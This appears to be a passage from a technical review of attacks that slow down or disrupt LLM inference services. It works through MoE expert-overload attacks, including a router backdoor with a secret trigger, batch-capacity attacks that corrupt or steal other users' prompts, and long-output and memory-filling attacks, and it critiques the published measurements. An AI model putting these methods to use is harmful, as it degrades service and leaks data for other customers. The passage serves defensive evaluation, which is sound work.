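Suppose a batch has T tokens, each token uses k of the layer's E experts, and M GPUs hold E ÷ M experts each. The GPUs process k × T token copies in total, or k × T ÷ M each on average. A token can use each expert only once, so the most copies it can send to one GPU is k or the number of experts there, whichever is smaller. Dividing the largest possible load by the average gives the limit that Huang and colleagues derive:

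maximum imbalance = min(k, E ÷ M) ÷ (k ÷ M)

| Model | Experts (E) | Used per token (k) | EP size (M) | Experts per GPU | Maximum imbalance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 32 | 4 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 | 8 | 32 | 8 | 32 |

The formula simplifies to the smaller of M and E ÷ k. While one GPU has room for all k experts, the limit equals the number of GPUs, because in the worst case a single GPU does all the expert work. Once k experts no longer fit on one GPU, the limit stays at E ÷ k however many GPUs the operator adds. Mixtral reaches this maximum at four GPUs, Qwen3-30B-A3B at 16 and DeepSeek-V3 at 32, which is the EP size that DeepSeek used for the model's prefill.

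Sparser models use a smaller fraction of their experts for each token, which reduces the compute they need but also raises the maximum possible overload on one GPU.

DeepSeek-V3's real limit is slightly lower because a shared expert also processes every token. LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which each GPU runs the shared expert on its own tokens. If each GPU starts with the same number of tokens, this adds the same amount of work to each. If the shared expert is also as large as a routed one, the limit falls from 32 to (8 × 32 + 1) ÷ 9, or about 28.6.

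An attacker who has tampered with the model can push the imbalance close to its limit. Zhang and colleagues altered only Mixtral's router, so that a secret trigger sent tokens to two experts on the same GPU. On four GPUs, where the limit is 4, they measured an imbalance of 3.78. But the attacker knew where the operator would place each expert, and the attack relies on the experts staying there.

Mixing in ordinary traffic reduces the imbalance. If a fraction s of the tokens produces an imbalance I and the rest spread evenly, the overall imbalance is

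1 + s × (I − 1)

When triggered prompts make up 30% of the traffic, the formula gives 1.83 for this attack, and Zhang and colleagues measured 1.80. The formula assumes that all the hostile prompts overload the same GPU. If they are routed to experts on different GPUs, their effects partly cancel out.

### What happens when the attacker can't choose the experts

A customer who can only send prompts has less control. Huang and colleagues' attacker can get tokens routed to the same set of experts, but can't choose the set and doesn't know which GPUs hold it. By default, vLLM and SGLang place experts on GPUs in numerical order, starting with the first few on the first GPU. An expert's number is normally unrelated to which tokens are routed to it, so treating the experts as randomly placed is a reasonable first approximation.

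Suppose every token in a prompt chooses the same two of Mixtral's eight experts. Wherever one is placed, (experts per GPU − 1) of the seven places left for the other are on the same GPU. The imbalance is M if both experts share a GPU and M ÷ 2 if two GPUs split the work.

| EP size | Chance of sharing a GPU | Imbalance if shared | Imbalance if separate | Expected imbalance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
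| 2 | 3/7 | 2 | 1 | 1.43 |
| 4 | 1/7 | 4 | 2 | 2.29 |
| 8 | 0 | not possible | 4 | 4 |

On two GPUs, a layer most often has no overload, even though every token uses the same two experts. On eight GPUs, each expert has its own GPU, so six of the eight are always idle.

Much of this luck also averages out within a single request. Mixtral has 32 MoE layers, each with its own experts, so a prompt that overloads a GPU in one layer may not do so in the next. On two GPUs, both experts are expected to share a GPU in about 14 layers. Expert computation takes twice the balanced time in those layers and the balanced time in the rest, so the total would be around 1.43 times the balanced time.

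The expected imbalance is much further below the limit when tokens use more experts. If all of a prompt's tokens use the same eight experts, chosen at random from Qwen3-30B-A3B's 128, the busiest of eight GPUs holds 2.5 of them on average, so the expected imbalance is about 2.5 against a limit of 8. The chance of reaching that limit in a given layer is about one in 14 million. On 32 GPUs, the expected imbalance is 6.2 and the limit is 16. Spreading the model over more GPUs raises both the expected and the worst-case imbalance.

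These calculations assume that all experts are equally likely to attract repetitive text, but Huang and colleagues found that a small group of experts attracts most of it in the middle layers of the models they examined. If several of those experts share a GPU, many different repetitive prompts will overload it, and the imbalance will be higher than calculated. If they are on separate GPUs, the imbalance will be lower. An operator can influence this by choosing where to place the experts, which a later section covers.

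### Capping each expert's load

Some MoE designs prevent large imbalances by limiting how many tokens an expert can process from each batch:

capacity = c × (tokens in the batch × k ÷ E)

The part in brackets is an even share, and c is the capacity factor. With c = 1.25, no expert can have more than 1.25 times its even share, so no GPU can either. When an expert is full, the layer either drops further tokens, which then miss that expert's contribution, or sends them to another expert. Either way, the cap changes what the model calculates.

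Overloading an expert can harm other customers, because the expert's spare capacity depends on the other prompts in the batch. *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024) showed that hostile prompts can fill the experts that another user's prompt needs, causing the model to answer that prompt incorrectly.

The experiment used what the paper calls a toy setting, with the target prompt in a batch of eight prompts totaling 96 tokens. Mixtral normally has no cap on how many tokens an expert can take, so the experiment added one of 38. Mixtral sends each token to two of its eight experts, so an even share is 96 × 2 ÷ 8 = 24 tokens per expert, and the cap was about 58% above that. A random search then looked for hostile prompts that changed the model's answer to the target prompt.

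Standard capped routing assigns tokens to experts in batch order, so the last prompt is the most exposed. When Hayes and colleagues put the target first, the attack caused no error. The first prompt can still be affected if each token uses more than one expert, because other prompts' first choices may fill an expert before the router assigns the first prompt's second choices. The attack didn't work on Mixtral without the added cap.

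This is good evidence that the mechanism exists, but weak evidence of a practical threat. An attacker on a public service would need to get into the same batch as the victim and would normally have no control over the order within it. Shuffling the batch would make the attack less reliable. A cap as large as the number of tokens in the batch would stop the attack completely, because no expert could fill up. However, it would also allow the overload that the cap was meant to prevent.

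Expert-choice routing reverses the selection, so each expert picks a fixed number of tokens from the batch. This gives every expert the same load, but some tokens may get no expert, and a customer's output depends on other customers' tokens in the batch. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) uses this dependence to recover another customer's prompt from a shared batch.

A cap therefore replaces delays with changes to other users' answers, which latency monitoring won't detect. If users rely on those answers, this may well be worse than a delay. Mixtral as released has no cap, so operators who serve it that way face delays instead.

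## What measurements of expert overload show

The calculations so far count tokens per GPU, not the delay that customers notice. Most of the timing evidence comes from RepetitionCurse, an attack that Huang and colleagues described in a January 2026 preprint and later, with new measurements, at the machine learning conference ICML. The attack uses the kind of repetitive text described in the previous section. On clusters of eight GPUs, they found that it raised TTFT by 20% to 148%, depending on the model.

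To see how many models might be exposed, they collected the configuration files of 139 MoE models on Hugging Face, each with more than 1,000 downloads. About 55% had Mixtral's architecture and 14% had DeepSeek-V3's. They concluded that nearly all current MoE models are susceptible. This is reasonable given how these models route tokens to experts, but configuration files don't show how much each model would slow down. Counting models rather than downloads also exaggerates the importance of Mixtral, which slowed down more than most in the later tests. The 76 Mixtral-type models had about 750,000 downloads in total, while eight Qwen3 MoE models had about 2.6 million.

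### How unevenly the prompts load the GPUs

Huang and colleagues summarise the load in a bottleneck score. If ρ_e is the share of a prompt's tokens that use expert e, then

GPU average = (sum of ρ_e over the GPU's experts) ÷ (experts per GPU)

score = average, over all layers, of the highest GPU average in the layer

Suppose all tokens use the same two of Mixtral's eight experts, and two GPUs hold four experts each. In a layer where both experts share a GPU, that GPU's average is (1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 0.5. In a layer where they are on separate GPUs, the highest average is 0.25. Multiplying the score by E ÷ k, which is 4 for Mixtral, gives the imbalance used in the previous section: 2 when the experts share a GPU and 1 when they don't.

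The scores come from simulations that used recorded router outputs for repetitive prompts covering each model's whole vocabulary. The scores in the table are for expert placements that a load balancer had chosen based on ordinary traffic. The last column gives the expected imbalance if the experts are placed at random and every token uses the same k experts.

| Model | EP size | Score | Imbalance from score | Expected from random placement |
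| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 | 0.36 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4 | 0.56 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 | 0.24 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 8 | 0.37 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 16 | 0.55 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 | 0.15 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 32 | 0.38 | 6.1 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 64 | 0.59 | 9.4 | 9.7 |

The values in the last two columns are close. Repetitive prompts concentrate routing almost completely, but an attacker who can't choose the experts causes only about as much overload as would occur by chance.

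The imbalance grows with EP size because the average load per GPU falls while the load on a popular expert stays the same. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, each token uses eight experts, so with eight GPUs, each GPU processes an average of one copy of each token. With 32 GPUs, the average falls to a quarter of a copy, but a GPU that holds a single popular expert still processes one copy of every token, four times the average. When every GPU holds only one expert, the score approaches 1 for all the models, and the imbalance approaches its limit of E ÷ k.

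The score used by Huang and colleagues measures how close a model comes to its own limit, and sparser models have higher limits. It is therefore misleading to conclude, as they also do, that models with many experts resist the attack better at common EP sizes because they score lower. With 16 GPUs, Qwen3-30B-A3B scores 0.25 and gpt-oss-20b scores 0.55, but their busiest GPUs carry similar loads, at 4.0 and 4.4 times the average.

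### From uneven load to slower expert computation

For the preprint, Huang and colleagues ran 14 models in vLLM and timed the expert kernel, the program that runs all of a GPU's experts. They compared 200 repetitive prompts with 200 ordinary ones, each 20,000 tokens long. For seven of the models, the table shows how many times longer the kernel took on the busiest GPU, alongside the imbalance expected from random placement.

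| Model | Experts used | EP 2 | EP 4 | EP 8 | Expected imbalance at EP 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 8 | 1.49 | 1.82 | 2.65 | 4.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1 of 16 | 1.59 | 1.92 | 1.97 | 8.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 of 32 | 1.04 | 1.13 | 1.25 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 1.14 | 1.39 | 1.43 | 2.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4 of 128 | 1.01 | 1.13 | 1.35 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 1.49 | 2.5 |
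| Kimi-Linear | 8 of 256 | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 2.6 |

Every slowdown at EP 8 is well below the expected imbalance. Unlucky placement can't explain this gap for Llama 4 Scout, which routes each token to only one expert. If all tokens go to the same expert, one GPU must do all the work, wherever the operator has placed that expert.

One reason for the gap is that ordinary traffic is uneven too. *ZeRO-Prefill* (Su, Ruwase et al., 2026) found that during ordinary prefill on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the busiest expert received 16 times as many tokens as the least busy one. *RankCast* (Fu, Lu et al., 2026) measured an imbalance between GPUs of 1.47 to 1.76 when running the larger Qwen3-235B, which also uses 8 of 128 experts per token, on eight GPUs. If Qwen3-30B-A3B has a similar baseline, an attack that raises its imbalance to 2.5 makes the busiest GPU's load only 1.4 to 1.7 times as large as usual. The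 measured kernel slowdown of 1.49 falls within this range.

Imbalance without an attack also rises with EP size. When Fu and colleagues replayed recorded routing for larger groups, it grew from 1.60 with 8 GPUs to 3.45 with 32 and 5.30 with 64. Dividing the attack's imbalances for Qwen3-30B-A3B by these values gives about 1.5 with 8 GPUs and about 1.8 with either 32 or 64. By this comparison, most of the growth in overload comes from expert parallelism itself, and the attack multiplies the imbalance by a fairly steady factor. The comparison is only a rough guide because it mixes two models and different text.

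Fixed costs may explain some of the rest. *ISER-MoE* reports a formula for the time an MoE layer takes on eight of NVIDIA's GB200 GPUs, at an imbalance of R. *ISER-MoE* (2026) gives it as

time = 513 + 1051 × R microseconds

Raising R from 1 to 2.5 therefore doubles the layer's time. But Fu and colleagues found that, on their H800 GPUs, only about 2% of the expert kernel's own time at average load was fixed overhead.

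Llama 4 Scout's slowdown of only 1.97 times at an imbalance of 8 remains hard to explain. The baseline imbalance in ordinary traffic could explain it alone only if that baseline were about 4, far higher than Fu and colleagues saw on eight GPUs. Token counts may not predict kernel time on an operator's own hardware.

### Why the first token is delayed less

For the conference version, Huang and colleagues tested 13 models in vLLM on NVIDIA A800 GPUs. They used batches of 16,384 tokens, with hostile prompts making up half or all of each batch, and measured TTFT as well as kernel time. The results below are for fully hostile batches.

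| Model | EP size | Kernel slowdown | TTFT slowdown | Implied expert share of prefill time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8 | about 2.7 | 2.48 | 88% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 | 1.89 | 1.22 | 25% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 32 | about 3.2 | 2.15 | 52% |

The kernel slowdown for Qwen3-30B-A3B on eight GPUs was 1.49 in the preprint and 1.89 here, so the result depends noticeably on the test conditions.

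The last column comes from the formula 1 + f(A − 1) in the first section, where f is the share of time that a stage normally takes and A is its slowdown. Solving for f gives

f = (TTFT slowdown − 1) ÷ (kernel slowdown − 1)

For Qwen3-30B-A3B on eight GPUs, expert time makes up about a quarter of prefill (0.22 ÷ 0.89). The other three quarters don't slow down, so an 89% increase in expert time raises TTFT by only 22%.

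This conflicts with Huang and colleagues' own profiling. The preprint reports that the MoE part typically takes more than 60% of a layer's time, and the conference version reports that expert computation dominates in Qwen3-30B-A3B for batches of up to 16,384 tokens. If experts took 60% of prefill time, a 1.89-fold kernel slowdown would raise TTFT by 53%. Huang and colleagues also use the profile to support their projections of missed latency targets, so the disagreement affects those projections too.

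The quarter is closer to measurements from other systems. *Communicate the Change* (2026) reports that communication between GPUs takes 48–57% of a prefill step under expert parallelism. In one of its workloads, MoE computation took 37 milliseconds and attention took 15. Together, these 52 milliseconds were at most 52% of the step, so the step lasted at least 100 milliseconds and MoE computation took at most 37% of it. A profile of computation alone would make experts look dominant.

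Fu and colleagues provide a more direct check with a system that steers tokens away from busy GPUs. On eight GPUs, it cut the imbalance from 1.75 to 1.08 and raised prefill throughput by 19%. If only the load-dependent part of prefill got faster, that part took about 42% of prefill time before the change. Raising the imbalance from 1.75 to 2.5 would then make prefill take about 1.18 times as long, close to the 1.22 that Huang and colleagues measured on the smaller model.

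The implied share for Qwen3-30B-A3B doubles between 8 and 32 GPUs, although the model and the work per token are the same. A likely reason is that the formula assumes only the expert kernel slows down. Fu and colleagues note that communication time also grows with the number of tokens a GPU receives, so an overloaded GPU delays the exchange of tokens. This delay matters more when the experts are on several machines with a slower network between them, and the 52% probably includes some of the delay.

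The gain Fu and colleagues got from better balance fell from 16–19% with 4,096-token prompts to 4–7% with 32,768-token prompts, because attention took up more of each step. Expert overload should therefore matter less on a service that mostly handles very long prompts, even when token counts across experts are just as uneven.

### Tests on commercial APIs

Huang and colleagues also sent 100 repetitive and 100 ordinary prompts to each of 16 commercial APIs. They used 20,000-token prompts and requested one output token each time, so the response time approximated TTFT. For the 11 models known to be MoE, the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ranged from 1.51 to 4.73. The table compares some of these with the preprint's kernel slowdowns.

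| Model behind the API | Kernel slowdown at EP 8 | API slowdown, lower bound | Ratio of average API times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi-Linear | 1.07 | 4.73 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 1.31 | 3.23 | 4.9 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2.65 | 3.06 | 4.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.25 | 2.40 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.49 | 2.14 | 3.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.97 | 1.51 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 8B (dense) | none | 1.16 | 1.3 |
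| Qwen3-14B (dense) | none | 0.64 | 0.9 |

In the laboratory, Kimi-Linear was the least affected of the models tested, but its API slowed the most. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because providers spread such models over more than eight GPUs. That could be right for Kimi-Linear, whose imbalance can in theory reach 32.

Mixtral has only eight experts and a maximum imbalance of 4, so under the formula, routing alone can't produce the 4.9 ratio of its average API times. Routing alone could produce the lower bound of 3.06, but only if the imbalance is at its maximum, ordinary traffic is perfectly balanced and expert work takes at least 69% of the response time. A real service is unlikely to meet all three conditions, especially as the response time includes network time.

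The dense models are a useful control because they have no experts to overload. Qwen3-14B showed no clear slowdown, but Llama 3 8B showed one with a lower bound of 1.16, so something other than routing can delay repetitive prompts by at least 16%. The preprint treats a ratio above 1 as a sign of an MoE model, and infers from lower bounds of 1.77 to 2.97 that three ChatGPT models probably use this design. That inference is weak because one of the two dense models also had a ratio above 1.

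Caching could be part of the cause. Huang and colleagues made all the hostile prompts different so that a cache couldn't speed them up, but any cache hits on the ordinary prompts would have lowered the baseline and raised the ratio. Queues, content checks and changes in traffic during the test could also have contributed. The providers' hardware and expert placement are unknown, so the API results can't separate these causes.

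The preprint's abstract reported a slowdown of 3.06 for the Mixtral API as its main result. The conference abstract instead reports the range of 20% to 148% measured on eight GPUs, which is a better starting point for an operator's estimates.

### How much hostile traffic an attack needs

The TTFT slowdowns in the table above are for fully hostile batches, and Mixtral's was much smaller when only half of the batch was hostile. If the slowdown shrinks roughly in proportion to the hostile share, a batch that is one-tenth hostile would increase TTFT by about 15% for Mixtral and 2% for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

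One long prompt can fill a batch of 16,384 tokens, but a large EP group may process many batches at once. If every GPU is a data-parallel worker with its own requests and all the batches are the same size, a hostile batch on one worker makes up 1/8 of the tokens in a group of 8 and 1/32 in a group of 32. With the mixing formula from the previous section and a perfectly balanced baseline, the expected imbalances for Qwen3-30B-A3B are

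8 GPUs: 1 + (2.5 − 1) ÷ 8 = 1.19

32 GPUs: 1 + (6.2 − 1) ÷ 32 = 1.16

So a larger group raises the possible overload, but one hostile batch does about the same damage in either group. An attacker would have to fill many workers' batches at once to reach the slowdowns measured at EP 32. This is easier at quiet times, because idle workers contribute no ordinary tokens to dilute the attack.

### Effects on decode and on other customers

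Huang and colleagues tested only prefill, and their results probably don't carry over to decode, which is limited by memory bandwidth. Fu and colleagues found that kernel time in decode changed by less than 1.3% when they raised the number of tokens per expert from 1 to 64. Decode time depended instead on how many different experts' weights the busiest GPU had to read. On Qwen3-235B, each additional expert added about 0.52 milliseconds to TPOT. Repetitive text uses fewer experts, so it might even make a batch decode slightly faster. It can still delay other users' decoding if prefill and decode run on the same GPUs.

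Huang and colleagues also didn't measure how much the attack delayed other customers on a live service. Their API tests timed only their own requests, and measuring the delay to others would have meant degrading the service for real users.

The tampered-router attack by Zhang and colleagues is the nearest independent test, though not a replication. They ran Mixtral in vLLM on four RTX A6000 GPUs. With 94.5% of expert work going to one GPU, P99 TTFT rose to 1.43 times normal and throughput fell to 0.86 times normal. The delay was much smaller than Huang and colleagues measured for Mixtral on eight GPUs, although the overload was close to the maximum possible. Even the overloaded GPU's processors were busy only 50% of the time, compared with 46% under ordinary traffic. The average for the other GPUs fell from 45% to 31%. Communication or other waiting must have taken up much of the remaining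 time.

A 14% loss of throughput can still hurt other customers on a busy service. In the M/M/1 model from the section on latency targets, it would raise the load from 70% to 81% and roughly double the average wait.

Nguyen and colleagues found larger effects when they artificially skewed the routing. Standard expert parallelism was then up to five times slower than a version that redistributed the work. These tests show how much a given imbalance can slow a system, but not whether a customer can cause that imbalance with prompts.

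No one appears to have published a direct replication of RepetitionCurse. Huang and colleagues report that none of the commercial APIs rejected their repetitive prompts. They mention responsible disclosure but name no vendor, and no provider seems to have replied publicly.

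## When long requests fill GPU memory and block the queue

Expert overload affects only MoE models, but any model that keeps a KV cache can run out of memory. Each request holds its cache until it finishes, so a few dozen long requests can take up as much memory as hundreds of short ones.

### How many long requests fill a GPU

Older servers gave each request one unbroken region of memory, which wasted space as requests of different sizes came and went. vLLM introduced PagedAttention, which *Stream2LLM* (2026) compares to an operating system's memory management. It divides the cache into fixed-size blocks that can be anywhere in GPU memory, and a request gets another block only when it needs one. If a block holds 16 tokens, a 100-token request takes seven blocks and leaves space for 12 tokens unused. Because less memory is wasted, the server can admit more requests at once.

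The size of the cache follows from the model's dimensions, which Shi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Making Preemption Productive in Long-Output LLM Serving*, give for several models. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers, and each number takes up two bytes. The formula in the first section gives

2 × 2 × 128 × 8 × 32 = 131,072 bytes per token, or 128 KiB

Suppose an operator runs this model on a 48 GB GPU and lets the server use 90% of the memory, or 43.2 GB. The weights take about 16 GB. That leaves about 27 GB for the cache, enough for roughly 207,000 tokens if the server needs no other working memory.

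| Tokens per request | Requests that fit |
| --- | --- |
| 500 | about 415 |
| 8,000 | 25 |
| 32,000 | 6 |

A model's parameter count is a poor predictor of how much cache it needs per token. Qwen3-32B needs 256 KiB, while DeepSeek-R1, with about 20 times as many parameters, needs only 69 KiB because it stores keys and values in compressed form.

Long answers also take up more memory than their price suggests. Under per-token pricing, an 8,000-token answer costs 16 times as much as a 500-token one. But its cache is on average 16 times as large and stays in memory for 16 times as long, so it uses 256 times as much memory over time. (This ignores the prompt and assumes a constant TPOT.)

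### How one request blocks the queue

vLLM has a queue of waiting requests and a set of running ones, and by default it admits requests in order of arrival. Wang and colleagues describe what happens when memory is short. The scheduler checks whether the first waiting request fits into the free blocks, and if it doesn't, admission stops there. Suppose 200 blocks are free, the first request needs 300, and the 20 requests behind it need 10 each. All 20 would fit, but none of them can start until the first one does. This is called head-of-line blocking, and it can happen while the GPU has computing power to spare.

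SGLang can block its queue even earlier, because it reserves memory for up to 4,096 future output tokens per admitted request. On the example GPU, about 50 requests with high output limits would reserve all the memory, even if most of it was still empty. By default, SGLang moves requests that can reuse cached text to the front, but it returns to order of arrival when more than 128 requests are waiting. In either order, a request that doesn't fit blocks the ones behind it.

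### What preemption costs

Running requests keep using more memory after the server admits them. If they need more memory blocks than are free, the scheduler has to preempt one. According to Wang and colleagues, vLLM typically evicts the most recently scheduled request and puts it at the front of the waiting queue. If that request has a long history, it needs a lot of free memory to return, so it can hold up the requests behind it.

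The server can recover the evicted request's cache in two ways. Swapping copies the cache to the computer's main memory and later copies it back. Recomputation discards the cache and later reruns prefill on the prompt and everything the model has generated so far. SGLang and newer versions of vLLM use recomputation.

Recomputation is simpler than swapping but usually slower. A 10,000-token cache for Qwen3-32B takes 2.6 GB. Rebuilding it takes about 2 × 32 billion × 10,000 = 6.4 × 10¹⁴ operations, not counting attention. Shi and colleagues assume that a GPU can do 12,500 operations in the time it takes to move one byte to or from main memory. At that rate, the GPU could do only 6.6 × 10¹³ operations while the cache moved out and back, so recomputation takes about ten times as long as swapping.

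When GPU memory is almost full, a request that needs one more block can make the server evict another request that has thousands of tokens to rebuild. Customers pay only for their own tokens, so the customer whose request triggered the eviction doesn't pay for the rebuilding.

Faster recovery doesn't help a request that can't get back into memory, and requests can get stuck this way without any attacker. Shi and colleagues sent 399 olympiad mathematics problems to Qwen3-32B on eight H200 GPUs. The median answer was 17,089 tokens long. They tested vLLM with recomputation and two systems that also store caches in main memory. In each system, 21–23% of requests stalled for more than a minute, and about one in six stalled for more than five minutes. In a separate demonstration with less memory, one request paused for 21.5 seconds, produced 28 tokens and then paused for another 26.3 seconds.

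An operator who monitored only TTFT would have missed this problem. With recomputation, P99 TTFT in the mathematics test was just 68 milliseconds, probably because all 399 requests arrived within about 100 seconds, before their caches had grown enough to fill the memory. TPOT was more informative, with a P99 of 105 milliseconds against a median of 38, but the longest pause in each request shows the problem most directly.

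Admitting requests only when there is plenty of free memory prevents preemption, but requests then wait before their first token instead. In the same study, a simple cap on concurrent requests delayed first tokens by several minutes. Shi and colleagues instead built Stint, which saves evicted caches in main memory and guarantees each returning request time to produce new tokens. No request paused for more than 50 seconds, and P99 TPOT fell by about half. However, compared with recomputation, 74% of requests finished later, the median slowdown across all requests was 5%, and peak use of main memory was about four times as high. Stint redistributes a shortage of GPU memory, and Shi and colleagues didn't test it against hostile users.

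### Whether long answers delay other customers

Several attacks try to exhaust a service by making the model write very long answers. Engorgio searches for prompts that make the model less likely to end its answer. LoopLLM pushes the model into repeating itself, and ExtendAttack gives it long chains of trivial sub-tasks. Wang and colleagues note that earlier papers reported latency 7 to 10 times normal and treated this as a threat to the whole service.

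Li, Wang and colleagues make the most dramatic claims in *ThinkTrap* (2025), presented at the security conference NDSS in February 2026. Their attack uses only a model's public interface to find short prompts that produce very long answers. They report that a few such prompts per minute raised latency up to 100-fold, cut throughput to as little as 1% of normal, and in some cases made the service fail completely.

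In a preprint that same month, Wang and colleagues reported nearly the opposite. They served Qwen3-8B in vLLM on an L40S, a 48 GB GPU, with up to 16 requests in a batch. Even when LoopLLM prompts made up 50–75% of requests, normal users' TTFT rose by only about 3–5.7% and their TPOT by about 7%.

They credit continuous batching, because a long request holds only one of the batch's 16 places. For a stable server with free memory, they derive the limit

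average increase in TTFT ≤ prefill time of the hostile request ÷ number of places in the batch

The formula doesn't include the length of the hostile answer. If the hostile prompt takes 160 milliseconds to prefill and the batch has 16 places, other users wait at most 10 milliseconds longer on average. But this limit applies only while the batch has free places. If long requests occupy all 16, everyone else has to queue even though memory is free.

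A separate measurement in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) supports this. Forty short requests slowed down by 2–7% at the median and 0–4% at P99 when they shared a server with eight 800-token requests. Under the usual rule of thumb, P99 latency would rise two- to tenfold. However, 800 tokens is not very long, and eight such requests would use only about 3% of the cache on the example GPU.

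Continuous batching reduces queueing, but requests in the same batch still compete for memory bandwidth. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) measured a short request's TPOT when it shared a batch with long-context requests. One long-context request raised TPOT by 38% to 11.1 milliseconds, and two raised it by 80% to 14.4 milliseconds. Each added about 3 milliseconds, which is consistent with the GPU having to read every request's cache at each step. An operator with a tight TPOT target can therefore miss it well before memory is full.

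### Why ThinkTrap's servers collapsed

Li and colleagues used very different servers from Wang and colleagues. In their main test, Li's team ran an 8-billion-parameter model on four RTX 2080 Ti consumer graphics cards and sent it ten hostile prompts per minute, with answers of up to 32,768 tokens allowed. They ran the model with Transformers, a general-purpose model library, while Wang's team used a dedicated serving engine.

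The results suggest that this server was very slow. It still slowed down significantly when Li and colleagues limited answers to 256 tokens, and it remained stable only with a limit of 128. At ten answers per minute, these limits amount to at most 43 and 21 tokens per second, so if those answers were the main load, the server's total capacity was somewhere around these figures. By comparison, a batch of 16 requests in the vLLM tests produces about 460 tokens per second at the normal TPOT of 35 milliseconds.

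A lack of continuous batching would explain much of this, and Li and colleagues don't mention using it in the test. *Clairvoyant* (2026) describes servers that handle one request at a time, so a short request must wait for a long one to finish. This is the kind of delay described in the earlier attack papers. Many small deployments probably still work this way, so Li and colleagues' result matters for them, but it's a poor guide to a large commercial service.

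The cards also had little memory to spare. Memory use on the busiest card rose from about 4 GB to 8 GB, and after 80 prompts many requests failed or timed out. In the conference slides for *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) add that some processes crashed.

In another test, Li and colleagues used the serving engine MindIE to run a 70-billion-parameter model on eight Ascend 910B processors with 64 GB of memory each. This service also collapsed after several tens of hostile prompts, even with a filter that stopped repetitive answers, so small hardware can't be the only explanation. They don't give an output limit for this test, so it's hard to tell whether the scheduler, the memory or something else caused the collapse.

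Memory alone could be enough if the output limit was high. If hostile requests arrive at a steady rate and each generates n tokens, the average number of tokens in the cache is

requests per second × TPOT × n² ÷ 2

because the number of requests in progress and the average size of their caches both grow with n. The table applies this to ten requests per minute on the 48 GB example GPU, with a TPOT of 35 milliseconds and no other traffic.

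| Tokens per answer | Requests in progress | Cache needed, as a share of available memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4,096 | 24 | 24% |
| 8,192 | 48 | 94% |
| 16,384 | 96 | 377% |
| 32,768 | 191 | 1,509% |

At 4,096 tokens per answer, most of the memory stays free, and continuous batching can protect other users as Wang and colleagues describe. At 32,768 tokens, the same ten requests per minute would need 15 times the available memory. The two papers therefore conflict less than they seem to, because long answers mostly delay the attacker while the server has free memory and places in the batch, and delay everyone once either runs out.

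Li and colleagues' headline figures are still hard to interpret. Their introduction attributes the 100-fold latency and the 1% throughput to a server with 16 Ascend processors that received five prompts per minute, but neither server in their evaluation matches that description. They don't describe any ordinary customers' requests in these tests. On commercial services, they measured only how long the answers became, not whether other users had to wait.

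### What happens once memory is full

Wang and colleagues then built an attack called Fill and Squeeze, which estimates from response times how full the server's memory is and adjusts its requests to keep it nearly full. They tested it on vLLM with single L40S GPUs. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, where the last two rows use different kinds of prompt:

| Attack | Mean TTFT | P99 TTFT | Mean TPOT | Preemptions | Attack requests | Attacker's cost |
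| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.15 s | 0.27 s | 35 ms | 0 | 0 | none |
| Engorgio | 0.12 s | 0.24 s | 48 ms | 0 | 4,613 | $1.18 |
| LoopLLM | 1.80 s | 58 s | 114 ms | 1,104 | 295 | $0.80 |
| ExtendAttack | 0.85 s | 12 s | 80 ms | 538 | 529 | $0.92 |
| Fill and Squeeze, plain text | 11.05 s | 400 s | 194 ms | 618 | 180 | $0.75 |
| Fill and Squeeze, ExtendAttack | 35.95 s | 409 s | 182 ms | 524 | 73 | $0.42 |

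With plain-text prompts, mean TTFT rose from 0.15 to 11.05 seconds, but the delay was very uneven. If 1% of requests waited at least 400 seconds, they alone added at least 4 seconds to the mean, so most users probably waited much less than 11 seconds. On Gemma3-12B, however, mean TTFT rose from 0.13 to 98 seconds, close enough to the P99 of 168 seconds to imply that long waits were common.

The number of requests is a poor guide to the damage. Engorgio used 25 times as many as the plain-text version of Fill and Squeeze and didn't raise TTFT at all. At Wang and colleagues' example prices of $0.50 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens, Engorgio's cost implies an average of at most about 170 output tokens per request. It therefore seems to have failed to produce long answers on this model, so its result isn't evidence that long answers are harmless.

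LoopLLM and ExtendAttack produced long answers, and both hurt other users. LoopLLM raised mean time to first token (TTFT) 12-fold and caused more preemptions than Fill and Squeeze. This weakens the claim by Wang and colleagues that earlier attacks are largely ineffective against modern servers. Those attacks don't estimate how full the memory is, but enough long requests can still fill it.

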